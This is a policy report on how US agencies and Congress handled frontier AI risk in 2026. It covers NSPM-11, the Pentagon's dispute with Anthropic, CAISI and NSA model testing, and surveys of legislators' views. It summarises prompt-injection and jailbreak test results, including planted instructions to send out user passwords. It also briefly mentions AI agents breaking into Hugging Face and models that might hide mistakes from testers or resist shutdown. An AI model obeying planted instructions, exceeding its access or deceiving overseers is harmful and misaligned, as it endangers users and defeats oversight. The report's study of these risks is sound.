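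The Energy Department's weapons laboratories know what it takes to build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Testing models requires this knowledge because an answer can sound expert and still leave out the step that makes a weapon work. Only someone who knows that step can tell how dangerous the answer is, and much of the knowledge is secret. The department's laboratories were also the first to run frontier models in classified settings. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named the department as one agency that could test whether AI could help with such weapons. But the June executive order gave it no task, because the order's tests cover only hacking.

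CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks, is mostly concerned with what happens to organizations such as hospitals and water companies when an attacker has a capable model. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, as saying that the agency was preparing a binding directive on AI-enabled cyber threats. CISA can use such a directive to make civilian federal agencies repair their systems, but not to control what AI companies build.

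Unlike the other agencies, CAISI studies the model itself rather than an enemy, a weapon or a target. That would make it a natural choice to test models for loss of control, but it cannot compel companies to cooperate, and in June 2026 the White House gave the NSA the leading role in testing.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon's worry about dependable supply became public through its dispute with Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people without a human decision.

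In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept. Amodei refused on February 26. Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk and made the label formal on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic.

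Hegseth's side has a serious argument. Voters choose the president, the president commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what the law allows. Nobody elected Amodei, yet a private supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has a veto over military decisions. Commanders also can't plan operations around a tool whose maker may object at the last moment.

However, a "lawful use" standard leaves the Pentagon a great deal of discretion. Its main rules on autonomous weapons are in a department directive that the secretary of defence can rewrite, and NSPM-11 ordered him to update it. A supplier that accepts any lawful use is therefore partly agreeing to rules that its customer can change. In the dispute, military leaders rejected a limit that the developer set and could enforce. This doesn't show that they wanted weapons with no human oversight, since the present directive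 requires room for human judgment over the use of force.

Two courts then reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found that officials had acted without "any articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

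On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon 2–1 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The rulings can both stand because the department had used two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The appeals court considered a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, and the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

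Neither court had to decide whether Claude was safe enough to direct a weapon, which was arguably the most important technical question in the dispute. The public argument was mostly about who had the right to decide it. The Pentagon's label referred to the risk that a company would interfere with a working system. Loss of control is a different risk, in which the system doesn't do what either the company or the commander wants. A developer's limit on autonomous weapons might reduce the risk of losing control, but Pentagon leaders treated the limit mainly as a threat to supply.

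Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. Axios reported that by early May the White House was developing guidance to help agencies get around the label and adopt the company's new models. Officials could not ignore Anthropic because Mythos was so useful for finding software flaws, and because they worried about what others could do with it.

### What NSPM-11 orders

Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy when he signed NSPM-11 on June 5. Security agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as testing or an urgent operation,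 but must report them to the White House.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to speed up adoption by changing their buying procedures so that staff could use the newest models from several companies. Using several suppliers means that no single one can obstruct the government. The departments also had to plan more secure computing centres and a test range for trying out AI in security work.

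The NSA's AI Security Center is to work with willing companies to protect their models from theft. It might warn them about foreign hackers, help vet their employees, stage practice attacks or improve the security of their data centres. The memorandum specifically mentions distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs. This can be done through the same public service that ordinary customers use, so preventing break-ins isn't enough.

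The same October deadline applied to two documents on safety: a joint strategy for managing AI risk, with basic security practices for all the agencies, and a standard set of methods for testing and verifying AI systems. Trump also required a classified annex by early September.

Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz directed the Pentagon office that dealt with policy on emerging capabilities. The two emphasise different aspects of the memorandum.

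Nguyen notes that the government depends on models it did not design and could not build. He thinks the memorandum is a way to gain leverage over the companies that can build them. The government offers these companies large contracts and joint security research, but can threaten cancellation. It then tests the models itself instead of relying on suppliers' claims. He calls this "assured intelligence" and rejects the idea that officials must choose between speed and safeguards.

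Nguyen's main reservation is that the contract terms settle who controls a deployed system but leave open whether the developer, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress should decide what counts as acceptable use. He wants Congress to write into law the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the testing rules and the revised rules on autonomous weapons, and to fund independent evaluation.

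Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" between NSPM-11 and the memorandum it replaced, which Biden issued in October 2024. He approves of both documents making human commanders responsible for how the armed forces use AI, but doubts whether this White House will respect the checks that make such responsibility real. He also asks how the country gains from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

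Others read the same memorandum very differently. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift away from putting governance first. EPIC, a privacy organisation, finds only lip service to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare, who follows arms control, sees a more cautious administration because the memorandum requires rigorous testing and bans unauthorised surveillance. These readings conflict less than they appear to, since a memorandum can both speed up buying and tighten testing.

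Horowitz's case for continuity is good on human responsibility but weaker on loss of control. The public text of NSPM-11 calls for reliable and controllable systems, which would help, but it has no equivalent of the Biden memorandum's tests for whether models can act maliciously on their own or automate AI development.

The ban on outside interference could also cause trouble. If a developer discovered that a model it had supplied to the military had learned to hide its mistakes from testers, it would need government approval before changing the model or switching it off, even though it might understand the fault better than anyone. Approval might take only minutes, and there are obvious reasons not to let a company shut down a system that soldiers are using. Still, members of Congress such as Ted Lieu want a kill switch in every AI system, and NSPM-11 ensures that the developer of a military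 system cannot use one without the government's approval.

### CAISI's agreements and tests

On May 5, 2026, a month before NSPM-11, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The agreements, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, let CAISI examine models both before and after release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public has never used.

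Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can find out what a model could explain if someone got past the safeguards. If a public model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, testers learn only that its safeguards worked that time. Users keep finding jailbreaks, and a thief could retrain a stolen model to stop refusing. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can join through a task force called TRAINS, so a nuclear weapons expert can judge answers that CAISI's own staff could not.

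In late 2024, CAISI, then under its old name, published the results of joint tests with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The AI development tests are relevant to recursive self-improvement.

Its September 2025 evaluation compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on ability, cost and security. In one test, testers planted malicious instructions, such as an order to send out a user's passwords, in the material an AI agent was working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as the American ones to follow the instructions. In another test, which used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

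These numbers are useful to a business choosing a model. They measure how easily an outsider can hijack or misuse a model, but not whether it would resist correction or try to escape. CAISI published another evaluation of DeepSeek in May 2026, and in July its parent body, NIST, launched a separate testing platform. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform uses exclusive data to grade how models perform in selected areas. Data that developers haven't seen should make it harder for them to prepare a model for the test.

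### Whether civilians or the NSA should run the tests

The June executive order gave the main decisions on frontier models to the NSA's director and reduced NIST to a consultative role. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the national cyber director and to Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked them to let CAISI continue working alongside the agency and to publish CAISI's research where possible.

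OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the president's choice of the NSA in the same week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's plan would also have CAISI measure recursive self-improvement, which the June order's cyber benchmark does not. So the dispute was partly about which dangers the government would test for, as well as which agency would do the testing.

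OpenAI has its own interests in the plan, which would also override state AI laws. A company may expect a science agency without enforcement powers to be easier to deal with than an intelligence agency. But the case for a civilian agency doesn't depend on OpenAI. Published findings let outside researchers check the government's methods and let hospitals and banks avoid unsafe models. Budd mainly argued that open research helps the whole field improve. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. If a test reveals a new kind of flaw, part of the agency may prefer to keep it secret and use it.

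The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, argues against accepting high-stakes AI outputs solely on trust in institutions. The same objection applies to the government's tests, because if the NSA declares a model safe and publishes nothing, outsiders can only trust the agency.

The best argument for having the NSA test models is that some tests require secret information. Its staff know how real attackers work and which American systems are vulnerable, and they can compare a model with methods that no civilian has seen. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models by attacking them. The encryption episode supports the case for secrecy, because a public report on the companies' progress over the summer might have shown China where to look. It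 is weaker evidence for leaving CAISI out, since the companies told CAISI as well as the NSA.

Who runs a test is a separate question from who sees the result, though much of the argument confuses the two. CAISI can already test in classified settings, and the NSA can publish when it chooses, as it did in December with a warning and guidance on replacing vulnerable encryption. Hacking and weapons tests often need secrecy. But evidence that a model hides its mistakes or resists being switched off would be very useful to other developers, who might find the same fault in their own models, and of little use to a criminal. Officials could share such a finding without publishing the test itself.

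By the end of 2026 the NSA seemed to be winning. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the voluntary system is now close to the licensing that David Sacks warned of in May. It may well have stopped dangerous releases, but a company whose model is rejected has no public standard to appeal to, and outsiders can't tell whether officials found a real danger or were just being careful.

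### Loss of control in public and in secret

The intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, their official list of dangers to the country. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI about a page and wrote that it was "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". It added that developers should reduce the risk of "AI autonomy" before anyone deploys such systems widely. The second remark follows a passage on weapons, targeting and intelligence analysis, so it probably refers to military systems that act without enough human checking, though the words could also cover a model escaping from a laboratory.

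Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then Director of National Intelligence, went further when she presented the assessment to senators. She wanted humans to stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". That is a fair description of loss of control and one of the clearest by a senior intelligence official, but it takes up only one clause. Her next paragraph was about China, which aims to replace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030.

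The assessment treats other threats in much more detail. The agencies estimate that the number of missiles able to strike the United States will grow from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they name the countries responsible. They give no estimate for AI systems acting against human wishes, and they don't describe how this might happen or what the warning signs would be. Their list of top concerns for the homeland, which ranges from drug trafficking to weapons of mass destruction, also omits AI. The document concentrates on the coming year, so it is unlikely to cover dangers that develop more slowly.

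Such a list can quickly become outdated. In March the agencies expected the threat to encryption to come from quantum computers, which no country had yet built at the required scale, but by December two companies had found weaknesses using mathematics alone.

Politics probably affects the list too. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) finds that AI is far more prominent than in 2024 or 2025, but that AI disinformation, which officials discussed at length in 2024, has almost vanished. The Trump administration had closed much of the government's work against disinformation in the meantime. The analysts would still have known about the danger, so a danger's absence from the public version is weak evidence that they don't recognise it.

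The idea of loss of control had reached the security bureaucracy. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small company hired by the State Department, published a report warning of two dangers from advanced AI, its use as a weapon and loss of control, which in the worst case could threaten humanity with extinction. The company proposed legal limits on the computing power used to train a model. The report carried a note that it did not reflect the government's views, and neither the Biden administration nor the Trump administration that followed adopted the limits.

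Some research that the government does to meet mission needs would also help with loss of control. NSPM-11 tells the agencies to prioritize research on making AI steerable and controllable, though "in fulfillment of mission requirements". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, may take on part of this. Horizon cites AI Forge, DARPA's initiative with the National Science Foundation, as an example of the agency's work on the foundations of AI security, including robustness and control. A method for controlling a military system could later help to control a more capable one. But engineers who want a dependable tool may stop testing once it works on its missions, while someone worried about loss of control would also test how it behaves when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

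NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response covers worse performance and lost or leaked data, whether from a malfunction or an attack. It doesn't clearly cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the agents were performing extremely well and no outsider was attacking them. An official could stretch the definition to fit, but the drafters don't seem to have had such a case in mind. Klare lists rogue behaviour by advanced models among the reasons for the administration's new caution. That may be true of some officials, but NSPM-11, which predates the July incident, doesn't mention rogue behaviour.

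The classified record may cover models that resist correction, even if the public record does not. The June cyber benchmark, the annex to NSPM-11 and some of its testing methods are secret, and the threat assessment offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. The encryption talks stayed secret for months, so officials were acting on a danger that no public document described. But the NSA already had the job of stopping that threat, while NSPM-11 gives no agency the job of watching for loss of control, which Gabbard has publicly named as a danger. If signs of it appeared in a government test, CAISI or the NSA would probably see them first, but the cyber benchmark would not require either of them to look.

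## How many legislators take catastrophic AI risk seriously

The security agencies keep much of their thinking about AI secret, but members of Congress give speeches, question witnesses and sign letters in public. Anyone can use that record to count the members who take catastrophic risk seriously, but it is hard to decide which concerns qualify, because one member may fear hackers with a powerful model, another a model that nobody can stop, and a third the end of humanity.

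### The count of January 2026

On January 16, 2026, the LessWrong user zroe1 published *What Washington Says About AGI* on the site, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. zroe1 used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for public statements about AI by each member of Congress. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how concerned they were about existential risk, and how much competition with China drove their views. On the China scale, 0 meant that China played no part in the member's position, 50 that it was one motive among several, and 100 that it was the only one.

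Claude found no substantial statements about AI from 151 of the 535 members, or 28 percent, and zroe1 left them out of the charts. Among the other 384, zroe1 found roughly 20 who were "AGI-pilled", internet slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. The post names 21, which is about 4 percent of Congress and between 5 and 6 percent of the 384. Seven of the 21 are senators, a higher proportion than in Congress as a whole.

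zroe1 also noted whether each of the 21 seemed concerned about safety.

| Concern about safety | Democrats, and Sanders (independent) | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, with no "somewhat" or "maybe" (10) | Blumenthal, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu, Sanders, Sherman, Tokuda, Wasserman Schultz | Hawley, Moran |
| "Somewhat", "mostly" or "maybe" concerned (4) | Beyer, Murphy | Crenshaw, Rounds |
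| Not concerned, or not clearly so (7) | Slotkin | Burlison, Crawford, Guthrie, Mace, Ricketts, Westerman |

The parties are almost level on AGI, with eleven members from one and ten from the other, but they differ on its consequences. Eight of the ten members with unqualified concern caucus with the Democrats, while six of the seven without it are Republicans, most of whom worried only about losing the race to China. Nancy Mace of South Carolina said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison." Across Congress, zroe1 found no clear partisan split in the AGI scores, but most members with the highest scores for existential concern were Democrats.

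These groups are so small that moving two or three people would change the pattern. zroe1 also thought that moderates might be less worried than members at either end of the spectrum. A reader objected that this could be an illusion because Congress has few moderates of any opinion, and zroe1 agreed that the evidence was weak.

### What the count can and cannot support

The scores are noisy because language models are unreliable at rating people from 0 to 100 and can give the same statements a different number on another try. zroe1 reduced the noise by averaging over the scores GPT-4o was likely to give instead of taking a single answer. zroe1 also checked a sample of the scores and many of the quotations by hand, finding at least one minor mistake, and released the data and the code, most of it written with AI help, so others can look for more.

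A more serious problem is that the labels mix different dangers. The instructions for the existential score reserved the top marks for people who think AI is a risk "to humanity—not just the US". A senator deeply worried about a cyberattack on American power stations would therefore score low, even though such an attack could be a catastrophe. The labels in the list of 21 are looser. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, counts as somewhat concerned because he talks about technologies with both civilian and military uses, which is a worry about misuse. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, gets the same label, though he focuses more on jobs and the effect on people's spiritual lives. The one quotation given for Josh Hawley is about transhumanism. So not all 14 members in the top two rows fear losing control of AI.

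The list also leaves out people such as Ritchie Torres, whose remarks on superintelligence at the China committee's June 2025 hearing were among the clearest statements of belief in very powerful AI by any member. It does include Jill Tokuda, though zroe1 admits that her place depends on very few statements. Raja Krishnamoorthi's place is better supported. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter issue about the same hearing, quotes him as saying of both American and Chinese AI that "it should not be released until we know it's safe".

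Even done perfectly, this method would measure only what members have said in public. A reader who had recently started working in politics warned zroe1 that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, since every bill has some flaw to cite. Silence is also hard to interpret, because some of the 151 may never have thought about AGI, while others may have thought about it a good deal and seen no advantage in talking about it. The 4 percent is best read as the share of members who had publicly expressed a belief in AGI by the start of 2026, and it is probably somewhat low.

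### Measures of attitudes to AI in general

In early June 2026, for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur used public statements and bills to sort 256 members into those generally critical of AI, those generally positive and those in between. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 percent in either party held the other party's majority view.

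Unlike zroe1, Mathur emailed every member to ask whether she had described their position correctly. Ten gave interviews and 38 others sent statements. Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, about one in eleven of those she covered, until their press staff began calling to say their positions were more nuanced. She had put Dave Min in that group because of his warning at the House roundtable in April, but moved him to the middle after he sent a statement that also praised AI's innovations. If a human reader's labels change that much when members can respond, a model's labels probably have errors at least as large.

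Those changes may also reflect what members want voters and donors to hear. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Mathur that the AI industry was spending heavily on the election and that this affects members of Congress. A Democrat might be quite worried about AI but not want to appear on a public list of its critics.

Mathur did not measure concern about catastrophe. Democrats in her article complain about job losses, the cost of data centres and chatbots that say dangerous things to children, while Republicans mostly talk about regulation, electricity and China. A member can be critical of AI for all of those reasons without having considered loss of control. The sharp party divide she found is therefore compatible with zroe1's even split on AGI, since a Republican who expects AGI within a few years may be very positive about AI for that reason.

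Polls of congressional staff have a similar limitation, because aides' expectations about legislation don't show how dangerous they think AI is. An aide who fears a catastrophe could be the most pessimistic about Congress acting in time. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) surveyed 85 senior aides, split almost evenly between the parties, and found that a quarter thought Congress was likely to override state AI rules in 2026. In the April 2026 edition, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11 percent expected a federal AI framework to pass before the end of the current Congress. In an earlier Punchbowl News poll, 13 percent had expected AI regulation to pass in 2024. The questions differ, and with samples of this size chance alone could move a result by ten points, but aides seem to have had little faith in legislation throughout.

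In another staff survey, by CNCT Capitol Pulse, 57 percent of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules on AI, as the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported in February. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. The question covered who should regulate AI but didn't ask what might go wrong with it.

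Penta Group surveyed the largest sample, 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that 27 percent said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Policymakers and staff are becoming more familiar with AI as a research assistant. Someone who uses a chatbot every morning to summarise the news will learn that it is quick and sometimes wrong, but not much about how a model behaves when it works alone for hours and has a reason to get around its limits.

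### Hearings, word counts and briefings

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted references to AI in legislation, committee reports and the papers of the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members. The total for 2019 and 2020 was more than three times that of the previous Congress. It included 173 pieces of legislation, 70 committee reports and 243 research papers, so half of the documents came from the research service rather than from members. The count shows rising attention to AI but not how much of it concerned catastrophic risk, since a bill about AI in farming and a warning about extinction would each count as one mention.

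Close reading of hearings gives more detail but covers fewer people. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six Senate Judiciary hearings from 2023 and 2024, including Richard Blumenthal's sessions with AI executives and scientists. It examines 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, a few lines at a time, to find recurring ideas. This method is good for learning which accounts of AI senators were hearing, but it can't show how many senators believed them. Two of the six hearings were also about journalism and election deepfakes.

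AGI had appeared in official documents by mid-2024. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a proposal by Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young for an analysis of how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be. Only Rounds is on zroe1's list of 21 legislators. Omitting the other three may be fair, since senators can want a question studied without having an answer to it, but the count depends heavily on where the scorer draws the line.

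ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, reports that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on extinction risk since mid-2025. The figure combines members with aides. The group would have reached about 19 percent of members' offices if every briefing had been for a different office, and fewer if several were for the same one. The group also counts 195,000 messages that it helped citizens send to elected officials, but that number doesn't measure whether the messages had any effect.

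In Britain, ControlAI has asked politicians to commit themselves publicly, and it says more than 110 UK lawmakers have joined a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. A similar list of US legislators would be much more informative than a tally of meetings, because someone who agrees to a public statement has at least decided that the idea won't embarrass them, while an aide can sit through a briefing out of politeness.

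Other records of contact have the same weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum on AGI that the federation held in the Capitol in September 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Volunteers with PauseAI, which wants a treaty to halt frontier development, also met congressional staff in 2026. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, describes useful questions and some signs of interest but says the meetings are hard to evaluate. Staff are usually courteous to visitors, and sceptics may also ask good questions.

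### A survey of national security practitioners

Views in the executive branch are harder to count, since most officials rarely speak in public and those who do are expected to support the president's policy. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring them. It reports a survey of 111 practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked in the federal government or still did. Of those, a third had served in the Executive Office of the President, nearly half in the Pentagon and 17 percent in Congress.

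The survey had separate questions on misuse, loss of control and extinction. Misuse by adversaries was the most common worry, and 72 percent of respondents put it among their top three threats. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. About a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within the next 50 years below 1 percent.

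These people had clearly heard of all three dangers, yet they gave them very different odds. The figure for loss of control is hard to interpret, because "outside human control" could mean a system that has taken over a country's power grid or one that escaped control on a company's servers for a weekend. Someone picturing the second case could reasonably answer 75 percent without being especially alarmed.

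The institute has sometimes overstated the results. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) quotes Mariami Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the median estimate was only 33 percent. The survey's most striking result is that 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, or three in ten of the full sample. Many of the others declined to name an acceptable level, which was reasonable given how odd the question was.

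The sample also leans towards people who already care about the subject. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of those who took part, 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute supported the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important issue.

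These answers and zroe1's 4 percent therefore do not show that the executive branch understands AI risk better than Congress. The 4 percent figure covers every legislator, including those who spend their time on farming or veterans' hospitals, while the survey answers come from volunteers who mostly work on AI. Many of those volunteers have left government, and the main results combine former White House officials with former congressional staff. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the officials and legislators who handle AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues knew of no earlier public data on the national security community's views on these matters, and their own survey cannot be used to rank the branches, so people who believe the agencies are ahead have to argue from the agencies' expertise, access to evidence and actions.

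### How far each warning had spread by late 2026

Most members who follow AI at all probably worry about AI-enabled attacks. zroe1 found that most members who discussed AI were already thinking about China, which might use AI to break into power grids, so the danger was easy to grasp. Mythos then provided a real example in April. Neither zroe1 nor Mathur counted this worry separately, so "most" in the first sentence is an inference from these signs.

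Loss of control concerned far fewer legislators at the start of 2026, but it seems to have gained the most attention during the year. In September, LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties were proposing policies amid growing concern that developers were losing control of their models. Several of the members who now speak about it most, including Ro Khanna and Greg Casar, were not on the January list. Even Elissa Slotkin, the only Democrat zroe1 placed among the unconcerned, introduced a bill in March to limit the Pentagon's use of AI, including around nuclear weapons, although the bill is as much about careless use as about a model that resists its users.

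The signatures on two September letters to Trump about AI and China give a rough minimum. The eleven Democrats on the House China committee and seventeen Democratic senators signed them. Adding the Republicans Hawley and Moran brings the count to 30, nearly 6 percent of Congress. Some signers may have cared more about diplomacy or about an election in which AI was unpopular. But the count leaves out House Democrats outside the committee, who signed neither letter, and any Republicans who are worried but haven't said so publicly. A reasonable guess is that 30 to 60 members now see loss of control as a danger the government should address. The upper figure is a judgment that a careful survey could easily change.

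Extinction is the catastrophic AI risk that the fewest legislators take seriously. The best starting point is the ten members whom zroe1 classed as having unqualified concern, though not all of them have publicly treated extinction as a real possibility. Ted Lieu, who said AI could "destroy the world, literally", and Bernie Sanders have. Don Beyer complained about people in the industry who tell him that AGI is far off or that someone can always unplug it, and said he did not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously". Eli Crane's question in April about engineering our own destruction may also count. Allowing for members these sources missed, perhaps 10 to 20 have publicly treated extinction as a real possibility.

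If few legislators take extinction risk seriously, that is weaker evidence of ignorance than if few took loss of control seriously. Most practitioners in the 2026 survey had considered extinction and thought it very unlikely. Many of them still thought a catastrophe short of extinction was likely enough to plan for, and a legislator could consistently hold both views.

These figures all describe the Congress elected in 2024, so neither zroe1's data nor Mathur's includes the new members who arrive in January 2027. Repeating zroe1's full method would cost about $300, and a version that scored attacks, loss of control and extinction separately would be worth considerably more than that.

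## Who has the technical staff and the evidence

People in Washington often say that the executive branch understands AI better than Congress does. The claim combines technical expertise with access to the evidence, and an institution can have one without the other.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on June 11, 2026, that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified" systems during a test. An unnamed official later gave a narrower account in an Associated Press story on SecurityWeek. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Exploiting a vulnerability may take several more steps that the model can't manage.

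Warner had access to a secret result that most legislators knew nothing about. Whether he described it correctly depends on his or his staff's expertise. The official had a motive to play the result down, and nobody without access can tell which of them was right.

### Experts who work for Congress

Congress once had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which in its last years had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $20 million a year. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw the office. Its analysts consulted specialists on every side of disputed questions, such as whether a missile defence could work. They then published the options and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one.

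The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 stopped the office's funding the next year as part of a promise to shrink government. Critics also complained that its studies took too long to be useful. Slow studies would be a serious problem for AI policy, because companies might release several new models during a one-year study.

Two other bodies now do most of this work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has since grown to more than 100 people. The Congressional Research Service has about 600 staff, who write background papers and answer members' questions in confidence on every subject Congress deals with. The two bodies nominally replace much of what Congress lost in 1995, but neither has the job of testing frontier models, and the GAO team also covers subjects such as vaccines and nuclear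 waste. GAO can inspect the records of an agency that tests a model, but it has no similar right to examine the model at the company that built it.

Members' own offices have even fewer technical staff. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, and few members would give one of those positions to a machine-learning engineer, even if an engineer would accept the salary.

Outside organisations such as TechCongress and Horizon fill part of the gap by placing fellows, specialists who work in a congressional office for about a year but are not paid by it. In June 2026 Horizon launched a faster programme for AI security, citing an urgent shortage of government staff who understand the subject. Horizon has an interest in reporting a shortage, but people with quite different politics report the same one.

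Critics usually object that whoever pays for the fellows can influence what members learn. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was paying for Horizon's fellows. The foundation had long treated AI catastrophe as a priority, and critics feared that its money would draw Congress towards speculative dangers and away from present harms such as biased software. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were helping to fund a different group of AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

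Fellows answer to the member they work for, but they can influence that member without saying anything false. If a senator has only one adviser who can explain AI, the senator will probably hear most about the dangers that adviser finds plausible. This is a good reason for an office to consult several people, or for Congress to pay for its own experts, but not for going without experts, because the senator would then depend on lobbyists.

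Short courses raise the same problem. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 teaching sessions in the three-day course that Stanford University held for congressional staff in August 2026. Topics included data, chips, health care, robots, schools and energy. Staff had one hour on making AI safe and robust, one on AI agents and 90 minutes on national security. An aide could learn enough to follow a hearing, but an hour is too short to learn how to tell a good safety test from a bad one.

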